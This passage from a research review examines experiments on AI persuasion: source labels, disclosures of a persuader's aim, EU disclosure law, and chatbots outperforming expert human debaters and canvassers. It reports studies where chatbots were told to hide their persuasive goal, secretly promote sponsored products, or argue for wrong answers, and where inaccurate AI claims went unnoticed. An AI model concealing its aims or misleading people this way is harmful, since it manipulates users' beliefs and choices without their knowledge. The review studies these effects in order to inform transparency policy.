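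Guesses about the source are harder to interpret than randomly assigned labels, because people's reactions to a message may influence their guesses. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that people agreed less with moral judgments they believed an AI had made, whoever had really made them. But they may have guessed that an AI made a judgment because they disliked it. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the correlation was reversed, and people who thought they had debated an AI moved further toward their opponent's position. Perhaps people who lose an argument are more likely to suspect that their opponent was an AI.

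### Arguing with a chatbot about false beliefs

The clearest disagreement is about live conversations. In *Artificial Influence? Comparing AI and Human Persuasion in Reducing Belief Certainty*, Goel and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief, such as that fraud was widespread in the 2020 presidential election. All of them argued with GPT-4o for up to five rounds, but some thought they were talking to ChatGPT, some to an expert, and some to another survey respondent who disagreed with them.

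People became less certain of their beliefs under all three names (an expert, a fellow respondent and ChatGPT), and 29% switched to the accurate view. The expert's name reduced certainty significantly more than the fellow respondent's, but ChatGPT's name did not differ significantly from the fellow respondent's. So there was no general advantage to seeming human. The result also doesn't show that the expert's name reduced certainty more than ChatGPT's, since a significant difference and a nonsignificant one can be nearly the same size. Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, nevertheless takes it as a sign that people still prefer human experts, and warns that a fall in public trust in AI would give people a reason to put human names on AI-written text.

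Two more experiments had a chatbot try to argue people out of conspiracy theories, and they led to different conclusions. They are reported in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) and *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026).

| | Boissin and colleagues | Ballot and colleagues |
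|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2025 | August 2026 |
| People analysed | 955 | 554 |
| Beliefs | Conspiracy theories, and other claims most experts reject | COVID-19 conspiracy theories |
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, two rounds | Claude Sonnet 4, three rounds |
| Alternative to the AI name | "Expert" | Communication student, journalist or social worker in training |
| Effect of the name | None detected | 5.88 points more persuasion under the human name |

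In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other dubious claims by about 5. Neither the name nor a more human-sounding style made a significant difference. The researchers contrast this result with earlier work reporting a preference for human communicators, including a 2023 paper by Palmer and Spirling, whose title says that language models can argue convincingly about politics "but humans dislike AI authors".

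Compared with a control group that chatted about the fire service, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.88 points under the AI name and by 13.76 under a human name. Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI name to do better, partly because they thought admitting a mistake to a machine would be less embarrassing. After the conversation, 12% of the AI-name group and 18% of the human-name group rated their belief below the midpoint of the scale, though that difference was not significant.

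These results conflict less than they seem to, because a true advantage of about three points for the "expert" would fit both. In the first experiment, the two kinds of belief divided people about as evenly as the two names did, so the comparison of names should have been about as precise as the comparison of beliefs. If it was, the data are consistent with an advantage of three or four points for the "expert". The interval around the 5.88 points found by Ballot and colleagues runs from 2.58 to 9.17.

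Boissin and colleagues also report a **Bayes factor**, which measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. It favoured a model that ignored both the name and the conversational style by about 518,000 to one. That ratio greatly overstates the evidence against an effect of the name alone, because the other model had six extra terms, covering the name, the style and all their interactions, and a Bayes factor penalises every term that doesn't help. Spread evenly, the penalty would be about nine to one for each term, which is decent evidence against an effect of the name.

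The word "expert" may have weakened the comparison, because the researchers never said that the expert was human. When participants in this group described the conversation afterwards, 45% clearly thought they had been talking to a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If many of them thought the expert was a machine, the two groups differed less in their beliefs about the source than the researchers intended. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result, but this check couldn't identify anyone with the same suspicion among the third who wrote too little.

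More people abandoned the study when they thought they were talking to an expert (47.5%) than when they thought they were talking to an AI (42.7%). If the most stubborn people left the expert group, the expert would look too persuasive. Boissin and colleagues reran the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and still found no difference between the two groups.

Exclusions are a bigger problem in Ballot and colleagues' study. They excluded 87 participants who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those who would otherwise have counted in the human-name group. The AI-name group lost nobody this way, so it still includes the sort of people who would have been suspicious of a human name. The researchers admit that they may have kept the people who were easiest to fool and also easiest to persuade. The excluded participants were similar to those kept in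 age, education and initial confidence, but none of these measures gullibility.

By a rough calculation, excluding the 87 doubters could account for most of the human name's 5.9-point advantage, but probably not all of it. If they had moved as much as the AI-name group did, including them would reduce the advantage to about 4 points. If they had moved only as much as the control group, it would fall to about 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero in this study. It would disappear only if they had become more than four points more confident in the conspiracy theory.

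Ballot and colleagues favour the explanation that the name mattered because the subject was health, where people may be warier of machines. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* mentions supporting work by Ji and Zhang, in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for some of the loss. But all the conversations in Ballot and colleagues' experiment, apart from those of the control group, were about COVID-19, so it can't show that the name would have mattered less on another subject. Standard theories of persuasion also predict the reverse, since people who care about a subject should pay more attention to the arguments and less to who is making them.

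Ballot and colleagues also suggest that opinion of chatbots had soured by the time they ran their study. People's opinion of a chatbot can change its influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans in the winter of 2025–26, telling participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party made it less persuasive when it then tried to correct their economic misconceptions. But Ballot and colleagues' study differs from the earlier one in subject, chatbot and human name as well as date, so comparing the two can't show that the date was responsible for the different results.

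The choice of human name probably deserves more attention than the date. In the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the supposed AI, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. That rating is understandable for a student practising how to discuss difficult subjects, but it would be odd for a stranger who disagrees with the participant, like the fellow respondent in the study by Goel and colleagues. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people distrusted the AI or found the students unusually neutral. The students also had a backstory and responded more slowly, and some participants may have wanted to be kind to a learner.

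The chatbot's style could also have played a part. Under both names, a second copy of the model rewrote the replies to sound more human, which made them less polite. People who expect a chatbot to be polite may have disliked this. But Boissin and colleagues found no sign that a human-like style worked better under one name than the other, so style is probably not the main reason.

An experiment could separate several of these explanations by using the same chatbot on health and non-health topics and presenting it as an AI, an expert, a trainee or an opponent. The researchers should also report the results with every doubter included.

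### What each result would mean

If a large study found that the name made no difference, a label saying the text was AI-written would do little to protect Maria from a bad argument. A person using the same words would have persuaded her too. But Boissin and colleagues think that few people could gather so many relevant facts during a conversation, so a human expert who could match the chatbot might be hard to find.

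An average of no difference can also hide effects in opposite directions. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with nearly 54,000 people. Huang and Wang found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, and that AI was weaker only in its effect on people's intentions. If some people distrust machines and others defer to them, the name could strongly affect individuals and still make no difference on average.

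If a human name persuades people more, an AI can gain influence by posing as a person. Taking the figures of Ballot and colleagues at face value, about 43% of the shift under the human name depended on a false belief about who was talking. If a real trainee had typed the same words, that belief would have been true and the shift presumably just as large. So a chatbot that lies about being human can pass the label comparison perfectly, while one that admits it is an AI persuades people less than the comparison would allow. Anyone using the comparison to judge legitimacy therefore has to know whether the chatbot used an AI name or a human name in real life, and whether that name was true.

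If the same words persuade people more under an AI name than a human name, some of the shift comes from people's faith in machines. That faith can be reasonable when the AI is better informed or less biased, just as it can be reasonable to believe a pharmacist over a neighbour. One way to test whether it is reasonable would be to put the AI name on both good and bad arguments. If the name helped both equally, people would be trusting the machine without checking whether it deserved it. This is mostly a worry about the future, because the experiments that measured actual changes in judgment found no significant advantage for the AI name. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, the upper limit of the interval was an advantage of 0.8 points over the human name.

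## Knowing what the persuader wants, not only what it is

Suppose Maria, the nurse, knew she was talking to a chatbot but didn't know that a campaign for assisted dying had set it up and told it to win her over without mentioning that goal. She would learn nothing new from an AI label. A label-swap experiment wouldn't detect the problem either, because it varies who seems to be speaking, not what the speaker wants.

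The **disclosure check** tests whether a shift would still happen if people knew the persuader's aim and method. Researchers compare people who talk to a persuader in the ordinary way with people who first receive an intent disclosure, a notice of what the persuader is trying to make them believe and how. Any part of the shift that disappears with disclosure depended on people not having this information. Because the check needs no human persuader, it is an alternative to asking what humans would have achieved.

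### Recognising a tactic

Writing about consumers and marketers, Friestad and Wright (1994) complained in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about it. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe **persuasion knowledge** as consumers' familiarity with common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. On this model, recognising a tactic changes what a message means to the listener. A shopper who hears that only two coats are left may take this as useful news. Once she recognises it as a sales technique, she learns something about the salesman instead. She may then look for objections, or buy the coat anyway because she likes it.

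The model suggests that an AI label might do little because learning that the speaker is a machine doesn't reveal a tactic. It also suggests that researchers should measure people's opinions as well as what they think of the chatbot. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that disclosure has often changed people's evaluations of AI-generated content more readily than their choices about what to select or share.

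### One chatbot, three notices

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested an AI label and an intent disclosure on the same chatbot. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each rated a policy, chatted with an OpenAI model that argued for it, and rated the policy again. The researchers instructed the model to act as a canvasser who persuades with facts and evidence, and not to tell the user that persuasion was its goal.

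One group saw a plain chat window. A second group first saw a card that carried the EU's "AI generated" badge and explained that their conversation partner was a chatbot. A banner repeated this throughout the chat. The third group's card added that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and said that it would not admit to persuading them. The card also quoted the instructions. The chatbot's server received no information about which notice a person had seen, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to it.

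| Notice | Average shift toward the policy (0–100 scale) | Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot | Openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 98% | 7.1% |
| AI identity | 13.1 | 99% | 7.5% |
| AI identity, aim and instructions | 6.3 | 99% | 15.5% |

After adjustment for the policy and people's first ratings, the identity notice changed the shift by only 0.06 points (90% interval −1.97 to 2.08). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to treat anything within 3.7 points of zero as negligible. The interval falls inside that range, so the result passed their equivalence test. That limit is fairly generous when the whole shift is 12.6 points, but the result would also have passed with a limit of 2.1.

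The experiment compares people who knew they faced an AI with people who knew it and had also read a notice saying so. It therefore doesn't show that a human name would have made no difference. Nearly everyone knew they were talking to a chatbot, including the people who saw no notice, and 29.5% of that group remembered seeing one.

The intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2). The best estimate is therefore that about half the shift depended on people not knowing the aim and instructions, though the data fit anything from a third to nearly three-quarters. The estimated effect went in the same direction on all 60 policies. An AI label can thus leave a shift unchanged even when a large part of the shift depends on a hidden aim.

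The disclosure may have removed more than half of the persuasion. This study also had no group without persuasion, so part of each group's shift may have come from answering the same questions twice. If that part was two points, the disclosure removed about 60% of the persuasion. Some people also missed the disclosure, since only 79% correctly recalled it afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced the shift by about 8.6 points among those who took it in, assuming it had no effect on the rest.

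People's behaviour fits the persuasion knowledge model fairly well. Those who saw the intent disclosure reported looking for flaws and thinking of counterarguments more than the others did. They also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They didn't become significantly angrier, and they sent slightly more messages, so they weren't simply refusing to talk. But they reported the counterarguing after giving their second opinion of the policy, so it may not have caused the smaller shift. People who saw no notice also suspected that the chatbot was trying to influence them, with awareness averaging about 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Apparently this vague suspicion protected them less than reading the instructions would have.

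People learned from the disclosure what the chatbot's goal was, how it would argue, and that it had orders to hide its goal. The experiment can't separate the effects of these facts. The orders to hide the goal may have mattered most, because they are evidence of dishonesty. A chatbot with the same goal and no orders to hide it might lose much less influence when people learn the goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in earlier research, so the shifts themselves would probably be smaller on other topics.

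### Was the smaller shift the better one?

An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, so the disclosure mainly reduced the influence of accurate information. The lost half of the chatbot's influence was therefore not necessarily illegitimate.

People can have good reason to discount accurate information in this way. A lawyer can say only true things and still leave out everything that hurts her client. Someone who mistakes her for a neutral expert will be too easily convinced, and learning whom she works for corrects the mistake. But people can also overcorrect and dismiss a good argument because they dislike being its target. To find out which happened, researchers could give another group the best accurate arguments on both sides. If that group moved by about 6 points, this would suggest that the disclosure corrected a mistake, whereas a move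 of about 13 would suggest that it prejudiced people.

A smaller shift might also arise partly because people understate, in their second rating, how far their views have moved. Someone who has just read that a chatbot intends to change her opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* gives some support to the possibility of overcorrection. In this experiment, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison warned some of their American participants that ChatGPT leaned toward the party those participants opposed. Over three rounds, ChatGPT tried to talk every participant out of a belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing.

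Before the chat, one group saw a blank screen, another read a general caution about bias in AI, and a third read that the training data favoured the other party. A fourth group read a version of the third group's message that added details about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. They also saw a photo of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was more likely to oppose.

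Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 after the blank screen, by 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the longer one. DiGiuseppe and Robison estimate that the shorter warning reduced persuasion by 23% (95% interval 9% to 35%) and the longer one by 28% (16% to 40%). Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% abandoned it completely after the blank screen and 22.1% after the longer warning. People who saw the longer warning also wrote more and argued more, much like those who read the chatbot's instructions in the British experiment.

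But these warnings didn't reveal the chatbot's aim, which was to persuade people of the economists' view. They suggested opposite political motives to Democrats and Republicans. The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone, yet the warnings reduced its influence on both parties. So a warning can shrink a shift in people's views even if it contains nothing true about the persuader's aim. A disclosure check therefore needs a disclosure that is accurate and relevant, or the check will measure how easily people can be made suspicious.

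### Warnings that changed little

Other disclosures have had less effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the catalogue at random as "sponsored". When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book. When it was told to promote them, 61.2% did. When the researchers also warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and put a "Sponsored" label on each of those books, 55.5% still chose one.

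The drop of 5.7 points is not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the reported standard errors gives a confidence interval from a drop of 12.5 points to a rise of about 1. The active promotion had added 34.4 points, so the warning may have removed anywhere from none to about a third of that effect, and almost certainly removed less than half.

Books may differ from policies here, because a reader who wants a thriller can reasonably accept a sponsored one if it sounds good, whereas someone judging a policy needs to know what the other side would say. The warning also revealed less than the British one, since it didn't quote the chatbot's instructions. Many people seem not to have absorbed it. When Salvi and colleagues asked participants to identify the promoted books, their average accuracy was only 35.1%, despite the labels.

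The same experiments included a version of the disclosure check after the choice. People decided whether to keep their book or swap it for a dollar, then decided again after learning which books the researchers had sponsored. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in every group whose chatbot had promoted books, including the group with the warning and labels. Only about a third had kept it at first, so the share fell by roughly a seventh. Most people stood by their choice even after learning how the chatbot had influenced it.

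In another version, Salvi and colleagues told the model to hide its intent. Only 40.7% of participants then chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% when the model could promote the books openly. People noticed the promotion less often, but hiding it meant giving up much of the sales pitch. Hiding an aim therefore doesn't always increase a persuader's influence.

Warnings had even less effect in research on AI writing assistants. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested slanted ways to complete their sentences. Their stated attitudes moved toward the assistant's slant. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards made a difference. This may be because people were completing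 their own sentences and had no opponent to argue with. If recognising a tactic works by prompting counterarguments, it may not help much when the persuasive words seem to be one's own.

### Human persuaders hide their aims too

A defender of AI persuasion could point out that human persuaders also benefit from concealing their aims, as when salespeople open with friendly small talk. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined 17 comparisons, all from before modern chatbots, between people who received a persuasive message with and without a warning. The warning reduced persuasion by an average of 0.38 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.48), compared with 0.25 in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the older warnings varied and some revealed only the topic and the speaker's position. But they suggest that an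 AI isn't unusual in losing influence when its aim is revealed.

Wood and Quinn also found that warnings could have the opposite effect before a message arrived. In 20 other comparisons, people who expected a persuasive message moved toward its position by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn attribute this to people agreeing early to avoid the embarrassment of being talked into something later. This is another reason not to assume that the opinions people express after a warning are their true ones.

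In everyday life, human and AI persuaders may still differ in how much influence they gain by concealing their aims. A canvasser with a party badge has already revealed roughly what he wants, so a voter would learn little from a further notice. People mostly turn to chatbots for help and may not expect them to be following a campaign's instructions. If so, concealment would add more to an AI's influence than to a canvasser's, although a columnist with a secret sponsor might gain just as much.

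To settle the matter, researchers would need at least four groups, with human and AI persuaders who either disclose their aims or hide them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both persuaders moved people by 12 points when their aims were hidden, so they appeared equally persuasive. If disclosure reduced the AI's effect to 6 points and the human's to 10, they would have tied only because people didn't know their aims. If both effects fell to 6, concealment would have helped them equally. The defender would then be right that the AI had no special advantage, but that wouldn't make concealment acceptable.

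None of the experiments described so far includes all four groups. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no human persuader, and the studies Wood and Quinn combined had no AI. Another team may have run the full comparison, but it would be expensive. At the British experiment's level of precision, detecting a three-point difference between the human's loss and the AI's would take roughly 5,300 participants. Human persuaders would have to hold half of the conversations, under the same instructions as the AI and without knowing who had seen the disclosure.

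### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, it requires providers of chatbots and other systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. This information made no measurable difference in their experiment. The EU's separate regulation on political advertising goes further toward revealing an aim by requiring political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. If personal data helped select the audience, recipients must also be told the main criteria and the logic behind them. That regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending its approach to them by adding a disclosure of intent to the AI notice. They warn that people may grow used to such notices and stop paying attention, and that a campaign could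 misreport its aims, so they want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

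## AI against human persuaders when the source is hidden

A canvasser and a chatbot can have the same aim and hide it equally well, yet differ in how many minds they change. Researchers measure this difference by having people and AI systems each make their own case for the same position, without telling the audience which is which. The first studies used written messages, and later ones used live conversations. The results depend heavily on which people take part, and these have ranged from survey volunteers to champion debaters.

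### Volunteers and political consultants

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that tested written messages on 4,829 Americans in late 2022. In the first experiment, 50 people recruited online wrote messages in favour of banning smoking in public places, and OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote another 50 from the same instruction. All the human writers supported the ban, and the most persuasive stood to win $100. Each participant read one message and rated the policy before and after, while a control group read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing. The second experiment did the same for a ban on assault weapons. The third covered other policies but had no human writers.

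Compared with the control group, the AI messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 points out of 100 and the human messages raised it by 3.4. For the weapons ban, the figures were 1.8 and 2.4. Neither difference between the AI and human messages was significant, and Bayes factors of more than 20 to one favoured a model with no difference. But effects this small make it hard to establish that the two were equally persuasive. On the weapons ban, the 95% interval ran from an AI disadvantage of 1.74 points to an advantage of 0.70, and 1.74 points is nearly as large as the AI messages' entire effect.

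The messages carried no label, and about 94% of the people who read an AI message on the weapons ban assumed a human had written it. Even so, readers thought the AI's messages came from someone better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human messages from someone more inclined to tell stories. The texts did differ in this way, since the human writers sometimes said "I" and the AI almost never did.

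Bai and colleagues suggest that the AI and human messages changed minds by different routes. The AI's messages may have worked partly by seeming factual and calm, and the human ones partly by seeming original. They also warn that their statistics can't establish this, and readers may have credited the author with good logic because they had just been persuaded. If the routes do differ, though, comparing only the size of the shifts misses something that matters for legitimacy. Maria, the nurse, might move five points on assisted dying because of figures from Oregon or because of a stranger's account of a bad death, and someone could object to one and not the other.

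In their experiment on GPT-4, Hackenburg and colleagues collected messages from political consultants, a higher standard than volunteers hoping for $100. The messages argued for or against three claims, that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that U.S. elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4's messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 points on average when arguing for a claim and by 2.4 points when arguing against one.

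The researchers also had GPT-4 write as a supporter of the reader's party, which made no significant difference overall. But in these partisan messages, GPT-4 beat the consultants on the right-leaning side of each issue, by 6.7 points when arguing that elections are rigged, 5.9 when arguing against vaccine mandates and 4.9 when arguing for deportations. On the left-leaning side, the consultants were slightly ahead on two issues and GPT-4 on one, and none of those differences was significant.

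One possible reason is that the consultants wrote less convincingly for positions they didn't hold. In that case, the right-leaning results would reflect weak human messages as much as strong AI ones. Whatever the reason, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the consultants when it argued that elections are fair, so it would pass a comparison with human persuaders. It would fail that comparison when it argued that elections are rigged, because it was much more persuasive than the consultants.

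### A quiz and a debating contest

By the middle of 2025, studies had found AI and human persuaders about equally persuasive on average. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the one by Bai and colleagues, and found a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not significant. But chance did not explain about three-quarters of the variation between the results, and AI was more persuasive in some while humans were in others. The model, the format and the subject together seemed to account for most of that variation, though the evidence for this is limited because there were only 12 results to explain and no factor had a significant effect on its own.

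One of the seven studies shows why the size of an effect isn't enough to judge whether a change is legitimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human persuader chatted with people taking an online quiz and tried to steer them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82% with Claude and 78% with a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55% with Claude and 62% with a human. Claude had more influence than the humans in both cases, and whether that helped or hurt people depended on whether it argued for the right answer.

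Claude also began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in getting people to follow its suggestions, but its lead shrank by about one point with each further question. People who had resisted one of Claude's wrong answers followed it less often afterwards, whereas resisting a human's wrong answer made no detectable difference. An AI's lead in a single conversation may therefore overstate its lead with people who have dealt with it for longer. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than humans only when arguing for wrong answers, but the researchers compared it with the human results from the first experiment instead of running the two side by side.

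Formal debates are closer than quizzes to disputes about values, most of which have no right answer, and each side has to respond to the other. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) set Meta's Llama 3.1 against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates of six turns each. Five people judged each debate without knowing who had taken part. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 by average score. It scored higher than the humans on qualities such as clarity and confidence, and about the same on evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

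These scores measure how well someone debated, not whether anyone changed their mind. A judge can award the win to a side she still thinks is wrong. Belluzzo and colleagues found that judges' views tended to move toward the side they had picked as the winner, whether that side was human or AI. But a judge who is already coming to agree with a position will probably think its defender argued better, so the win may not have caused the shift. The judges were also spectators, and nobody tailored replies to them. With only 100 debates, a 51% win rate is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 61%.

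### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

The most demanding comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Kobi Hackenburg led both this study and the study of consultants' messages, with different teams. The paper reports four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated one of ten UK policy positions, chatted by text with someone arguing for it and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

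The human persuaders came from several groups:

- 132 laypeople recruited online
- 87 laypeople selected through a separate four-round persuasion tournament
- 56 elite debaters with experience of world championships
- 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who typically had about 10,000 career conversations behind them

The human experts had time to prepare and incentives to do well. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance and held about five practice conversations each, and the researchers offered them cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week ahead and also competed for prizes. The AI models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information, which earlier work had found to be the most effective approach for changing attitudes.

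In the first two experiments, the AI moved people about 13.9 points further than the control chat did. Its lead was 8.2 points over laypeople, 4.6 over the elite debaters and 5.9 over the canvassers (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5). The lead over the debaters rises to 6.0 points if only the AI conversations in their own experiment are counted. The canvassers moved people 6.9 points, and the AI moved people almost twice as far.

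Hackenburg and colleagues found no human persuader who outperformed the AI, and the persuaders within each group differed little. The researchers estimate a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a debater two standard deviations above her peers' average would beat that average by only 1.4 points. Each debater held about 18 conversations, too few to measure any one person precisely. The study could therefore have missed an exceptional debater, but that person would have had to be very unusual to match the AI.

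Relying on facts does not seem to explain why the human persuaders lost to the AI. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. The AI outperformed these persuaders by 6.0 points, and their conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which humans relied mainly on facts.

In the first two experiments, people were somewhat more likely to quit after being matched with a human than with an AI. If those who quit would have been the easiest to persuade, the human persuaders would seem less persuasive than they were. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the AI's lead under worst-case assumptions about who had quit, and it remained above zero.

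### How hidden was the source?

The researchers never told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They didn't ask participants to guess either, because most had several conversations and the question might have changed how they behaved in later ones. So nobody knows how many people realised they were talking to an AI.

Many participants probably guessed that they were talking to an AI, because its average reply was 294 words long and arrived in less than a second, faster than anyone could type. Those who guessed correctly may have trusted the arguments more, or they may have trusted them less, as people did in the conspiracy experiment by Ballot and colleagues when the source was named as an AI. The AI's lead over the debaters therefore combines the effect of its arguments with the effect of people's guesses about who wrote them.

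No group was told the persuader's aim, so the experiments can't show whether an AI or a human loses more influence when people learn that aim.

### Why the AI was more persuasive

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by helping the human debaters and restricting the AI. They gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. In some conversations, they also limited the AI to the length and speed of a human debater. The table compares each kind of persuader with the unrestricted AI in the same experiment.

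| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Shift compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points less |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points less |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points less |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The debaters' disadvantage was smaller after coaching, but this doesn't show that the coaching helped, because the two figures come from different experiments. The coached debaters wrote slightly longer messages but took longer over them, so coaching evidently didn't help them type faster. Judging by the delay before each reply, they produced about 32 words a minute, compared with 34 before.

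Restricting the AI took some work. A computer can easily wait before sending a reply, and the researchers drew each delay at random from a realistic range. But the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new target each day to correct for earlier misses:

**next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)**

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of its conversations already collected. If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. Hitting that target would bring its final average back to 51.

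With its length and speed restricted, the AI lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters. The uncertainty around this tie is probably about two points in either direction, judging by the precision of the canvasser comparison. The tie still supports the simple explanation that the AI had won mainly because it delivered more text in a given time. If it had won because it was better at judging what to say, it should have kept more of its lead at human speed.

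The restriction changed length and speed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. A 92-second wait could also reduce persuasion by boring people. Participants enjoyed talking to the restricted AI less, by 6.4 points on a 100-point scale, and felt less understood, by 6.8. But the largest drops, about 11.8 points each, were in how strong they found the arguments and how much they felt they had learned. The restricted AI was less persuasive even though participants rated it 7.5 points higher on seeming human.

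Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text persuades because it contains more factual claims. An automated system counted checkable statements, such as figures or reported events. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and human persuaders.

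This part of the explanation is less certain than the effect of the restriction itself, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. A participant who is becoming interested may ask for more details, and the persuader will then make more claims, so the number of claims could partly be a result of successful persuasion.

It is also unclear why more claims would be more persuasive. Each might add a little weight. Or making many claims might raise the chance of including one that matters to a particular person. Maria, for example, might shrug at ten statistics and then change her mind over a legal safeguard she hadn't heard of. People might also treat a long list of facts as a sign that the case is strong, without considering the facts individually. This last possibility would presumably worry a critic of AI persuasion most, but Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell the three explanations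 apart.

The AI persuaders' lead in the conversations about UK policies did not come from sounding more certain. They used fewer words like "absolutely" and "completely" than the humans did, and adjusting for such words didn't reduce their lead. In the quiz study, however, Claude's lead seemed to come partly from its use of these words.

### Claims and accurate claims

Accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than all claims did, accounting for 75% of the differences between the 13 groups, compared with 89%. If people were persuaded by what they had learned, accurate claims should have predicted it better, though with so few groups, chance could explain some of the gap. The participants' own ratings are more worrying. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of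 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were also as closely associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were.

People had little chance to check the claims. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes leaves about 23 seconds for each, including the time spent reading messages and writing replies, so even a participant who wanted to check them could not have looked up many. A debater who makes a dozen claims at 34 words a minute gives the listener more time, though the listener may not use it.

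Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Two models could therefore produce the same shift as a canvasser even if one made fewer false claims than the canvasser and the other made far more. Comparing only the size of the shifts would not reveal this difference.

Outside researchers can't easily check the claim counts. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the research, doesn't allow most transcripts to be shared, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models. The measurements taken from the transcripts are public, so others can repeat the calculations, but they have to trust the automated system that did the counting and checking.

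### Donations to charity

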